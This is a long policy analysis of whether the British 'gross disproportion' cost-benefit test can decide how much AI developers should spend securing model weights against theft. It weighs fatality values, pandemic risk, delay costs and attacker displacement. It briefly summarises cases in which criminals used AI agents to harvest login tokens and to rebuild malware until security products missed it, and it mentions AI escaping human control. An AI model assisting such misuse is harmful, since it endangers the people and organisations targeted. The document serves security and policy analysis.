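Deaths account for most of the money value in a catastrophe calculation. Suppose a safety measure lowers each person's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and people will pay £25 each for it on average. In a group of 100,000 people, the measure would prevent one death on average, and the group would pay £2.5 million in total. British regulators call this sum the value of preventing a fatality, and American agencies call it the value of a statistical life.

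The Department for Transport's *TAG data book*, a set of standard values for appraising transport schemes, gives the official British figure. It was £1.14 million in 2000 prices, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. The pipeline operators' 2026 guide uses £2.5 million. The rail industry has its own figure, which its safety body, RSSB, revised in the 2025–26 reporting year, according to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs* explains that the road values cover direct economic costs and a human cost, which includes grief, suffering and lost enjoyment of life.

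American figures are three to four times higher. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main value for 2021 as $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Part of the difference may arise because American agencies mostly look at how much extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to be safer.

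Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary even within America. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, cite a study of airbags and used car prices that found a value of $9–11 million, and another of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist that found $3–4 million. A factor of three or four would matter in most safety cases, but for weight theft it is small compared with the uncertainty about whether anyone would use the stolen model to kill people.

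### Where the value stops working

The value of preventing a fatality is meant for small risks and can give absurd totals for very large ones. Valuing every life in Britain at £2.5 million gives a total of more than £170 trillion, or over 50 years of national output. Martin and Pindyck warn that such values may not add up sensibly across a whole country.

How much this matters depends on where the deaths occur. If a pandemic killed 800,000 people spread across the world, each person's risk would be about 1 in 10,000. Researchers estimate the value by asking about risks of roughly that size, so the usual figure is a reasonable guide. If all 800,000 deaths were in Britain, each resident's risk would be above 1 in 100, and the figure would be much less reliable.

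It isn't even clear whether the estimate would be too high or too low. People might pay far more per unit of risk to escape a large danger, but they cannot pay more than they have. Martin and Pindyck mention one study that put the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million and the most a person would pay to avoid certain death at $447,000.

Some British bodies have used a higher value for accidents that kill many people. In 2002 the company Railway Safety used £3.46 million for accidents with several deaths, or where the risk was close to intolerable, according to another answer in Hansard (2002). HSE had used £2.65 million, in 1997–98 prices, when it assessed a new system for stopping trains. An analyst who used one of these higher values and then applied a D of 10 would probably count the same concern twice.

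Losses to national security have no comparable price. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operation that used Claude against Ukrainian and European targets. The operators stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Nobody can say how many deaths the theft will cause, or on which side, and no survey has asked the public what it would pay to keep such a kit secret.

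If the analyst enters zero for losses like this, the calculation understates the benefit of controls meant to stop theft by states. Inventing a number is hardly better. The sensible course is to describe the loss in words next to the ratio and let someone with access to intelligence judge how much it matters.

### What economists would pay to avert a catastrophe

COVID-19 provides the best check on the scale of the damage. Shulman and Thornley quote an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The estimate assumed 625,000 deaths, about half the number the country has since confirmed. Even at $11.8 million each, those deaths would account for only $7.4 trillion. More than half of the cost came from other harms, such as lost output and lasting illness, so a calculation that counts only deaths will probably be much too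 low.

Shulman and Thornley use the $16 trillion figure to calculate that America should be willing to pay up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. They like this argument because it relies on how often such pandemics have happened, about once a century, rather than on a forecast of something unprecedented.

Their main calculation, which is more speculative, concerns disasters that kill at least 5 billion people through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. They think a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years would lower the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, and after heavy discounting, they put the benefit at $646 billion. This leaves out deaths abroad and future generations, so the true benefit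 could be far larger.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones then allows for the possibility that spending does not work very well. If the risk of extinction is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it, Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

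The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. Doubling it to 2% raises the best level of spending to 23.2% of GDP, and halving it lowers that level to 8.3%. At 0.1% the best level is zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the main inputs. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

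Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, estimate what share of its consumption society would permanently give up to eliminate each of seven threats. With moderate risk aversion, the share is 4.7% for bioterrorism and 15.9% for a very deadly natural virus. They call the inputs speculative, and their more durable finding is that the shares cannot simply be added. The seven shares sum to about 46%, but society would give up only 34% to eliminate all seven, because each sacrifice leaves people poorer and makes the next one harder to bear.

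A developer can ignore this complication when valuing a single control, because the sums are small compared with the whole economy. The complication would matter to a government adding up the benefits of protecting against every disaster AI might cause.

All these estimates support putting a very high value on preventing a catastrophe, but they don't measure how likely weight theft is to cause one. The risk Jones considers includes AI systems escaping human control as well as people misusing them, and Shulman and Thornley don't mention securing weights in the package whose cost they estimate. Treating a percentage of GDP from this literature as the value of guarding a model would therefore be a mistake.

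### How much a stolen model would help an attacker

The best experimental evidence on biology is fairly reassuring, though it is already old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

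Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and usually got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

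The models ran without safety classifiers, as a stolen model would, so the result is more relevant to theft than a test of an ordinary commercial product would be. But so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might benefit more from a model because they can recognise wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The newest model in the trial dates from August 2025, and a thief today would take a much more capable one.

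The evidence on hacking is more worrying. Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 account of misuse that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The Russian operation used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until those products could not detect it.

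Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and there is no comparison group to show what the same people would have done without AI. Still, Anthropic could monitor the attackers' use of its models and cut off their access, and except in one case of illicit copying, none of them had its most powerful class of model. Someone with stolen weights would have a better model and could use it without being monitored.

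Developers are also becoming less sure what their newest models can do. Axios quotes Anthropic admitting that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The harm from theft may therefore be hardest to estimate for the model whose theft would matter most.

### A £20 billion example

Suppose someone uses a stolen model to help start a pandemic that kills 800,000 people worldwide, about a ninth of the COVID-19 deaths that Jones reports. Valued at £2.5 million each, the deaths come to £2 trillion. If a theft has a 1% chance of leading to this, its expected harm is £20 billion. This figure leaves out illness, lost output, hacking and all other damage.

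The 1% is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it. The last column of the table shows what a developer might have to spend on a control that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point, if D is 10.

| Chance that a theft leads to the pandemic | Expected harm from one theft | Spending limit for the control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £200 billion | £20 billion |
| 1% | £20 billion | £2 billion |
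| 0.1% | £2 billion | £200 million |
| 0.01% | £200 million | £20 million |
| 0.001% | £20 million | £2 million |

The figures at the top of the table justify almost any control, while those at the bottom justify very few expensive ones. Whether a life is valued at £2.5 million or $11.8 million makes little difference by comparison.

One way to reach 1% is to assume that the weights have a 20% chance of ending up with a group that tries to cause a pandemic, and that having the model raises the group's chance of success by 5 percentage points. The first number looks high if the thief is a state that guards its copy well. The second depends on how likely the group would be to succeed without the model.

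If the group's chance of success was already 5%, and a stolen model helps as much as Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical task, the chance rises to about 7.1% and the expected harm is £8.4 billion. If the chance was only 0.1%, the same proportional increase gives an expected harm of £168 million. A modest improvement for a capable group could therefore do far more harm than a large one for a group with almost no chance of success. The trial provides little evidence about a group's initial chance, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out an attack.

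### Why the harm shrinks as other models catch up

Stolen weights lose their value to an attacker as other companies release comparable models that anyone can download.

The harm from a theft can fall faster than the time left before free models catch up. Suppose they take ten months to catch up with a new model. In the first month after release, having the stolen weights adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of the pandemic, and this monthly addition falls steadily to zero by the tenth month. A theft on release day therefore adds about 1 percentage point in total, which gives the £20 billion. A theft five months later starts at half the monthly risk and has half as long to run, so it adds only a quarter of a percentage point, or £5 billion.

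Several things would slow the decline. A rival's commercial model is a poor substitute for stolen weights if the rival monitors its users, so the decline depends mainly on how fast freely downloadable models improve. A thief with enough computing power could train the stolen model further, or use its outputs to build a better one. The thief would also keep any secrets stolen in the first month.

The attacks remain just as feasible after the decline, but theft is no longer their cause. The decline also does little to lower the value of a lasting control, because a developer that releases a new model every few months always has new weights to protect, and a cluster built to protect one model can also protect later ones.

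### Whether the numbers are only guesses

Nobody has observed a pandemic caused by stolen weights, so the 1% in the example is a guess. The figure of 800,000 deaths may be an even less reliable guess. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) describes pandemic costs as extremely fat-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the average. Suppose 99 out of 100 engineered pandemics would kill 100,000 people each and the other would kill 100 million. The average would be about 1.1 million deaths, and an analyst who studied only the 99 smaller cases would miss more than 90% of it.

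*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) goes further and rejects cost-benefit analysis for irreversible ruin, because it treats the harm as infinite. Valuing only people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley do, makes the harm finite but does not remove the difficulty. At £2.5 million each, the lives of the world's 8 billion people are worth £20,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance that theft leads to everyone's death would add £20 billion to the example, and no one can tell a chance of one in a million from one in ten million.

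Defenders of the method reply that a rough number can still settle a decision. Shulman and Thornley point out that their estimates need not be perfectly accurate, since it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, accepts that the uncertainty is huge but warns against abandoning important problems for lack of data.

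Suppose a control costs £100 million and lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point. With a D of 10, the developer has to install it if the chance that a theft leads to the pandemic is above 1 in 2,000. Nobody has to decide whether the chance is 1% or 3%, because both are far above that threshold.

The reply works well when every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of the threshold. It fails when reasonable estimates of the chance range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, as they roughly do for biology today. A developer that wanted to refuse the control would first have to narrow that range. A new laboratory trial with current models would cost far less than the £100 million control and could include trained biologists as well as novices.

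## What counts as the cost of a control

British regulators call the money, time and trouble that a dutyholder puts into a control the "sacrifice". HSE tells analysts to price every additional human, physical or financial resource the control uses. A draft of HSE's 2004 checklist, held by UKOPA, lists the costs of installation, operation, training and extra maintenance, along with the business a company loses if it has to shut a plant to fit the measure. Slides from an industry meeting (UKOPA, 2006) repeat the main items and refer to the published checklist, so the published version probably kept them.

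An AI developer spends the money on equipment and security staff. Researchers lose most of the time, because they may have to wait for approval or work without a tool that the control forbids. Trouble is vaguer, but it could include good researchers leaving for a company with fewer restrictions.

Slower research is likely to be the largest cost. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A company with that much money can buy hardware and hire guards far more easily than it can make up a lost month of research, though its ability to pay doesn't change its duty.

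Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, wants developers to isolate their systems, limit staff access and tighten controls on their suppliers. Mehta says these measures could slow AI development. But neither Mehta nor Faisal, in their accounts of the *Financial Times* report, says by how much, and a 1% slowdown would lead to a very different decision from a 30% slowdown.

Anne Neuberger has said that the labs could do a lot more, and should be required to. It is hard to dispute that they could do more. Whether the gross disproportion test would require it depends on the sacrifice involved. The mismatch Neuberger sees between the labs' warnings and their security spending is little guide to the size of that sacrifice, but it does suggest that some cheap improvements remain.

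### Pricing a month's delay

A control that made research 8% slower would put a developer about a month behind after a year. Different ways of pricing that month give very different results.

One way to estimate a control's cost is to use research spending. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes the cost of serving customers and presumably leaves out researchers' pay, so it is not a research budget. If half of it supports research, a month of research costs about $1.6 billion.

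Another way to estimate the cost of delay is to use lost sales. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. If the delayed model would have raised revenue by 10%, a one-month delay loses the company about $570 million in revenue. If half of that would have been spent on serving the extra customers, the lost profit is about $285 million.

The public loses too. If the new model is worth twice what customers pay for it, a month without it costs them another $570 million. People who would have benefited indirectly, such as patients waiting for a new drug, may also lose out.

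| Way of pricing the month | Amount | Treatment in British guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $1.6 billion | Counts only if the control makes the company spend more |
| Lost revenue | $570 million | Counts only after subtracting the costs the company avoids |
| Lost profit | $285 million | Counts |
| Customers' lost benefit | $570 million | Does not count, because the dutyholder doesn't bear it |

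A developer should usually not count its research spending during a delay as a cost of the control, although that is the most tempting figure to use. Anthropic would have paid for its computers and researchers that month anyway. The control raises spending only if the company buys extra research capacity to stay on schedule, and then there is no delay to claim for. HSE accepts only costs that are necessary for the measure, so a developer should claim the cost of catching up or the profit lost by waiting, whichever is lower. In this example, the lower figure is $285 million.

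Even that cost estimate could be too high. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed its falling profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. If a control left some research machines idle, the company might use them to serve customers and rent less short-term compute.

An hour of waiting does not necessarily delay a model by an hour. If a training run has two weeks left, a researcher who waits a day for access to an older model may not delay the release. Adding up everyone's lost hours would therefore exaggerate the delay, although a hold-up at the wrong moment could leave a whole team unable to work. A developer could get a better estimate by putting one research team under the control for a few months and comparing its progress with that of a similar team without it. Since the dutyholder has to prove its case, a developer that never tried this would be in a weak position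 to claim slower research as a cost.

### Costs that a developer could not claim

Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. A company that is building new clusters anyway can count only the extra cost of isolating one, not the cost of the whole cluster. If an ordinary cluster costs $10 billion and an isolated one costs $10.5 billion, the sacrifice is $500 million plus any slowdown in research.

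The timing of the work also affects the cost. Under HSE's checklist, a company that rejects a measure largely because of lost production should show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the result. When a measure lengthens a reactor outage that would have happened anyway, ONR counts only the extra days. Developers open new clusters often, so they could isolate each one before researchers start using it. A cost estimate based on halting work at an existing cluster would be hard to defend unless the danger was too urgent to wait for a new one.

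Other companies' costs do not count either. In ONR's example, two neighbouring sites have different owners, and the first cannot use the second's costs to argue against a measure of its own. Rosen's supply-chain controls would put some of the work on chip makers and cloud companies. The developer could count only what those suppliers charged it for that work.

A developer has to subtract a control's savings from its cost, and those savings can include the cost of ordinary accidents that the control prevents. A limit on access that prevented incidents like the deletion of Anthropic's computing jobs would save the cost of repeating the lost work, even if no one ever tried to steal the weights.

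### Profit forgone

ONR's guidance allows a company to count its own lost profit as a cost when weighing a control against other people's safety. HSE also accepts continuing production losses as a cost if a measure slows the work down.

HSE distinguishes lost production from deferred production. It treats production as deferred when a plant's life depends on operating time rather than calendar time. If an oil platform stops for a month, the oil is still in the field, so the operator may count little more than the interest on the delayed income and some additional running costs.

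A frontier model fits that description badly. Suppose the delayed model would earn $285 million a month for ten months, until rivals overtake it. If a one-month delay moved those ten months back, the developer would lose a month's interest on $2.85 billion, or about $8 million at 3.5% a year. If the rivals still arrive on the same date, the model earns money for only nine months and the developer loses the full $285 million. The second case seems closer to how the industry works, although the research is more like the oil, because a discovery made a month late can still be used in later models.

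The guidance doesn't cover profits from a product that doesn't exist yet. An AI developer has to forecast the sales of a model nobody has trained, without the years of past output that an oil company can cite for a platform. HSE warns that putting a monetary value on a sacrifice is often uncertain and expects a company to justify every figure, so a forecast prepared for investors would be more convincing than one prepared for the regulator.

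Counting lost profit also gives a developer stronger grounds to refuse a control as its sales grow. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. If profit per sale stayed the same, a control that stopped all sales for a day would have cost about 12 times as much at the end of that year as at the start. The test would still require the control if the expected harm from theft had grown as fast. But if sales grew faster than the expected harm, the test could require less protection from a company simply because its product was popular.

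### Ground lost to a less careful rival

Developers often argue that slowing down would let someone worse take the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock market filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Falling behind could hurt the company, and also the public if the rival that takes the lead is less careful.

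The company's own loss is probably a kind of lost profit, so it should count, but neither regulator says so directly. HSE's checklist mentions market share only as something a company may lose after an accident, and does not require companies to consider it. The pipeline operators objected in UKOPA's *Comments of HSE Papers on CBA in support of ALARP Decisions* (2004) that lost business, market share and reputation can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. A developer that counts the customers it would lose through slower research should also count those it would lose after a theft.

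How much business the developer would lose depends on who else has to adopt the control. A company that slows down alone can lose customers to faster rivals. If a regulator slows every company equally, few customers have a reason to switch, so the same control costs each company much less. The guidance doesn't specify which figure to use. A regulator writing a rule for the whole industry should use the lower one, with an allowance for business lost to foreign rivals it can't regulate.

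ONR does not let a dutyholder count harm to the public from risks that lie outside its own business and beyond its influence. ONR also lists "defence of the realm" among the national concerns that it cannot weigh. Under these rules, a developer could not refuse an air gap by arguing that a Chinese company might build a dangerous model first.

When ONR decides how to respond to a breach, it can also consider the wider public interest and the balance of risk beyond the dutyholder's business. By analogy, a regulator might give a developer longer to install a control if rushing would let a reckless competitor dominate the field, but the developer would still have to install it.

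The argument about rivals can also support better security, because theft helps rivals too. Suppose a control shortens a developer's lead by one month, while a theft would save a rival ten months of work. On competitive grounds alone, the control is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that theft by more than 10 percentage points. A developer that fears foreign competition has an especially strong reason to stop a foreign state from taking its weights.

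### When delay is a benefit

Some people want AI development to go more slowly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, discuss an open letter calling for the pace of development to be controlled. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned in December against letting AI systems improve themselves without adequate human supervision. If fast development is dangerous, a security control that slows research makes people safer even if no one ever tries to steal the weights.

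HSE's checklist gives this argument some support. When a measure aimed at one kind of accident also reduces other risks, HSE wants the company to count all the benefits. The company would then count the delay as both a cost, because it loses profit, and a benefit, because it reduces danger. This isn't double counting, since the lost profit is the company's and the added safety is a separate effect on the public.

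But it leads to strange results. Suppose a month's delay costs the developer $285 million in profit and prevents $30 million of expected harm by giving people more time to prepare for the new model. The ratio of cost to benefit is 9.5, so with a D of 10 the developer would have to accept the delay even if the control did nothing to prevent theft. A slow, badly designed approval system would also pass the test more easily than a fast one that protected the weights equally well, because each extra month of delay would add $285 million to the cost but $300 million to the benefit multiplied by D.

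The guidance is also lopsided because it would count harm to the public that a delay prevents, but not benefits that the public misses, such as earlier medical research. The regulators wrote these rules for factories and reactors, where few people think that losing a month's output is good in itself. HSE (2025) says it is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not mention this question.

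A regulator would probably do better to judge weight security controls only on the theft they prevent, and to count lost research time as a cost, not a benefit. If it thinks AI development is too fast, it can slow every developer directly. One company's delay would do little for public safety if its rivals kept going, and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not adopt most measures to pace development unless the rest of the industry does too.

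## Estimating risk reduction when the attacker is deliberate

The benefit of a control depends on how much it lowers the chance of theft, but the usual methods for estimating this were developed for accidents. Slabs over a gas pipe stop a certain share of careless diggers, and a digger who hits a slab does not go looking for an unprotected stretch of pipe. A thief blocked by one control may look for a way around it, and can also give up on that company and rob another. A successful theft may also leave no record to count.

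### Closing one route of two

Suppose thieves can steal a developer's weights by breaking in over the network, which works 30% of the time, or by recruiting an employee, which works 25% of the time. In the past, 80% of attempts on similar companies came over the network and 20% through an employee, so the average attempt succeeded 29% of the time. There is a 10% chance of an attempt each year, and a theft would cause £1 billion of expected harm.

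The developer could close the network route completely for £100 million a year. Going by the past record, only the attempts through employees would remain, and the success rate would fall to 5%. But thieves who find the network closed can recruit an employee instead, and if they all do, the rate would fall only to 25%. Closing the employee route would cost another £100 million a year.

| What the developer closes | Success rate | Benefit per year | Cost ÷ benefit |
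|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | – | – |
| The network, and its thieves give up | 5% | £24m | 4.2 |
| The network, and its thieves switch | 25% | £4m | 25 |
| Both routes | 0% | £29m | 6.9 |

The network carried 80% of past attacks, but closing it removes only about 14% of the risk if every thief switches to another route. With a disproportion factor (D) of 10, the developer must close the network unless more than 70% of the thieves would switch.

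When a control blocks one route to the weights, how many attackers try another depends on who they are. Opportunistic hackers will mostly move to other targets, but an intelligence service that wants these particular weights will probably pay to develop another route. A record of mostly criminal attacks is therefore a poor guide to how much a control would reduce the risk of theft by a state.

The example also shows a problem with judging controls one at a time. If every thief switches routes when one is closed, closing the network alone fails the test. Closing the employee route alone increases the risk, because those thieves move to the network, where they succeed slightly more often. A developer who judged each control separately could therefore refuse both, although together they cost only 6.9 times their benefit and the test requires them.

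Controls that block alternative routes should therefore be judged as a set. A developer could add an extravagant control to make the whole set fail the gross disproportion test, but removing each control in turn and measuring how much the attacker's success rate rises would expose this. Without the network control, the rate goes back up to 30%, and without the employee control it goes back up to 25%, so both belong in the set. Removing an extravagant control would barely change the rate, so the developer could leave it out.

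### Moving on to another developer

If two developers hold equally capable models, a control at one may send the thief to the other, which would lower the first developer's risk without making the public safer.

Police and intelligence agencies face the same problem with terrorism. The Home Office's impact assessment for a law on protecting public venues, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), treats some displacement of attacks as a benefit, because an attack on a less crowded place does less harm. It also cites the view of MI5, the domestic security service, that some targets attract terrorists more than others, so making the most attractive ones harder to attack makes terrorism less likely.

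This reasoning carries over to model weights fairly well, since a thief who can't steal the best model has to settle for a weaker one. If stealing the best model would do £1 billion of harm and stealing the next best would do £600 million, a control that diverts the thief from the first to the second prevents £400 million of harm, not £1 billion.

A developer might refuse a control by arguing that thieves would just steal from another developer, but if every developer argued this, none would protect its weights. The 1974 Act makes each employer answer for the risks of its own business, which suggests giving a control full credit for the thefts it prevents at that business. A regulator writing one rule for the whole industry could also give full credit, because thieves would have fewer easy targets left, but it would still need to allow for developers abroad that it could not regulate.

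### Why there is no failure record

Pipeline operators can estimate how often pipes leak because many pipes have leaked and someone usually notices. By contrast, RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models. A developer with no known thefts may have good security, or nobody may have seriously tried, or someone may have taken a copy unnoticed.

*Evaluation approaches for the protection of venues and public spaces from terrorism*, from the British security research centre CREST, calls one part of this problem "measuring a negative", because an analyst evaluating a protective measure has to estimate what would have happened without it. It adds that researchers have a poor understanding of how terrorists make decisions and how well the prospect of failure deters them. Some groups benefit even from a foiled attack, through the publicity and fear it creates. Thieves gain less from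 failure, which makes them somewhat easier to deter, but a failed attempt can still teach them where the defences are.

More data would help less than it does with accidents, because past attacks were shaped by the defences of the time and a new control changes what attackers do. Terrorism has a much longer record than model weight theft. The Home Office counted 24 attacks and 99 deaths in the UK between 2005 and July 2023, but concluded that predicting the number and nature of future attacks "is impossible".

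### Britain's law on terrorism at public venues

The *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025*, often called Martyn's Law, sets two duties to prepare for terrorist attacks at places where 200 or more people may gather. Both duties apply so far as is "reasonably practicable", and neither mentions gross disproportion. Section 5 requires whoever controls the premises to have procedures for an attack, such as evacuation and locking the doors. Section 6 requires larger venues and events to also take measures that make them less vulnerable, such as monitoring and physical protection.

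The government's reading of "reasonably practicable" is closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* (2026), the Home Office's official guidance on the law, states that "Reasonably practicable means proportionate". A venue weighs the purpose of a measure against its cost, time and difficulty, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted reactor operators to do.

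The Home Office also lets a venue consider what it can afford. In one of its examples, a rugby club worries that someone could drive a vehicle into the queue at its ticket booths. Bollards there would cost many thousands of pounds and require a substantial loan, so the club moves match-day entry to a rear entrance that a single removable bollard can protect. ONR does not consider affordability. Taking it into account could mean requiring more of a frontier developer with billions in cash.

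The duties are not yet in force, and the Home Office says the preparation period will last until at least April 2027, so the courts have had no chance to interpret them. A judge could still give the phrase the meaning it has had since *Edwards*, because Parliament chose the same words.

The law deals with the missing probabilities by assuming that an attack could happen anywhere. A venue asks what would make its premises less vulnerable and what would reduce the harm from an attack, without having to estimate how likely terrorists are to choose it. It must also consider how its measures work together. The Home Office gives a version of the two-route problem, in which there is little point in searching bags at the main entrance if people can walk in unsearched through another one.

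The law would have trouble passing a gross disproportion test. The Home Office's central estimate of the law's cost over ten years was £1.83 billion. The department could price only £20.4 million of benefits, all from reductions in ordinary crime. It valued preventing all 99 deaths at just under £300 million. At that rate, preventing every terrorism death for ten years would be worth about £160 million, about one-eleventh of the law's cost.

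That figure leaves out injuries, disruption and public fear, which the Home Office considered important but could not value in money. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2023), which checks the government's impact assessments, had complained that an earlier assessment gave no evidence that the measure would reduce terrorism, particularly at about 279,000 smaller venues. It rated the 2024 version, which covered 178,900 premises, fit for purpose. The law is therefore a poor precedent for the gross disproportion test, although it is a good precedent for acting without reliable probabilities.

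### Australian infrastructure and chemical plants

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 applies a similar standard to espionage, sabotage and natural disasters alike. According to Lander & Rogers' *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act 2022 explained*, section 30AH requires operators to identify hazards that pose a material risk to an asset, minimise or eliminate that risk "so far as it is reasonably practicable to do so", and mitigate the hazards' effects. This wording doesn't mention gross disproportion either.

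The Australian Logistics Council, which represents freight companies, quoted an earlier draft that used the words "reasonably possible". A British lawyer might read that as a stricter duty with less room for arguments about cost. The council was already complaining that the burden would be larger than the government had predicted.

Operators don't have to treat every conceivable attack as a serious risk, because of the word "material", but someone still has to judge which risks are material. The version of the Act published in June (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) contains a separate duty to report critical cyber security incidents. A similar duty on AI developers would slowly build the missing record of attempts, though it could not capture thefts that nobody noticed.

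HSE has come closest to applying its safety rules to hackers. Someone who tampers with the computers that control valves, alarms and shutdown systems at a chemical plant could cause an explosion, so HSE's *Cyber security* treats protection from deliberate attack as part of preventing major accidents. It describes guidance that HSE issued to its inspectors in March 2017 and tried out in inspections ending in May 2018. The page does not mention gross disproportion. A presentation by HSE (2017) said the guidance provides for "proportionate risk reduction" and named an international standard for safety systems as the regulator's benchmark.

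HSE's approach shows that a safety regulator can inspect defences against hackers, largely by checking them against accepted standards. However, it focuses on attackers who cause an accident at the plant and leaves out the protection of information on corporate networks. The harm from weight theft mostly happens elsewhere, after the attacker has copied the file.

### Why ONR treats nuclear security differently

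ONR enforces both safety and security at nuclear sites, and uses the gross disproportion test only for safety. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that a security threat comes from an "intelligent adversary", whose deliberate and planned actions are "not amenable to numerical risk estimation" in the way that many safety concerns are. For security, its inspectors instead consider:

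- the government's current assessment of the threat, from outsiders and insiders
- how attractive and vulnerable each target is
- the characteristics of the nuclear material and the facilities
- the harm that a theft or an attack could do

ONR knows the gross disproportion test as well as any regulator, and it decided not to use the test for the problem that most resembles weight theft. This decision is the most serious evidence against applying the test to model weights.

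ONR objects to numerical estimates of risk, but the gross disproportion test does not have to be numerical. An inspector could apply ONR's four considerations to model weights and then ask whether the cost of a further control was far out of proportion to the protection it would add. The inspector would need a government assessment of the threat to AI companies and would need to know what a thief could do with the model.

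Network security law sets a milder test, under which electricity and water companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures. This test also requires a judgement about risk, so the difficulty of predicting an intelligent attacker remains. It only removes the gross disproportion test's presumption in favour of safety, and that presumption matters most when nobody knows how attackers will respond.

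### Whether the test needs reliable probabilities

The objection is that regulators can't compare a control's benefit with its cost unless they have a reliable estimate of the probability of theft. None of these regimes fully resolves this. Martyn's Law requires venues to assume an attack and take proportionate measures, Australia leaves operators to judge which risks are material, HSE relies heavily on standards, and ONR doesn't apply its risk framework to security. These regimes show that regulators can require protection without estimating the probability of an attack, but not that they can identify gross disproportion that way.

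The venue law suggests a way to simplify the problem. The chance of theft is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and only the first requires guessing an attacker's intentions. If a regulator assumes that a serious attempt will occur, the developer only has to estimate how much its controls lower the chance of success.

Developers can partly measure this by hiring people to attack their systems. To account for attackers switching routes, the developer should tell the testers which control is in place and give them time to find a way around it. Testing only the closed route would repeat the mistake in the two-route example. If the testers get in, that is strong evidence that another route needs closing. A state might still succeed where they fail, because a foreign intelligence service is probably more capable and can threaten an employee's family.

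The developer can then calculate how likely an attempt must be for the test to require the control. In the example, closing both routes prevents £290 million of harm per attempt and costs £200 million a year. With a D of 10, the developer must close them if the chance of an attempt in a given year is above about 7%. Intelligence agencies may not be able to say whether the chance is 20% or 60%, but they could probably say whether it is above 7%, and a lower chance would be surprising for a leading developer.

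A regulator should probably set this assumption itself, using the government's threat assessment, because a developer would have a reason to choose a low figure. Assuming an attack also makes more sense for frontier developers than for venues. Most village halls will never be attacked by terrorists, but there are only a few frontier developers, and foreign intelligence services know all of them.

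Uncertainty about the value of the harm is a bigger problem. If a theft would do £100 million of harm instead of £1 billion, the threshold rises from 7% to 69%. At £10 million, the developer could refuse the control unless it expected about seven attempts a year. Reasonable estimates of the harm vary by far more than these figures do, so even perfect knowledge of the attackers' intentions would often not settle whether the control is required.

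## Two-person rules

Uncertainty about the harm from a theft matters less when a control is cheap. A two-person rule for access to weights, at least in its ordinary form, is probably the cheapest of the three controls. Nobody can open the weights alone, so an employee who wants to steal them has to deceive or recruit a colleague, and a hacker who takes over one person's account still has to get past a second person.

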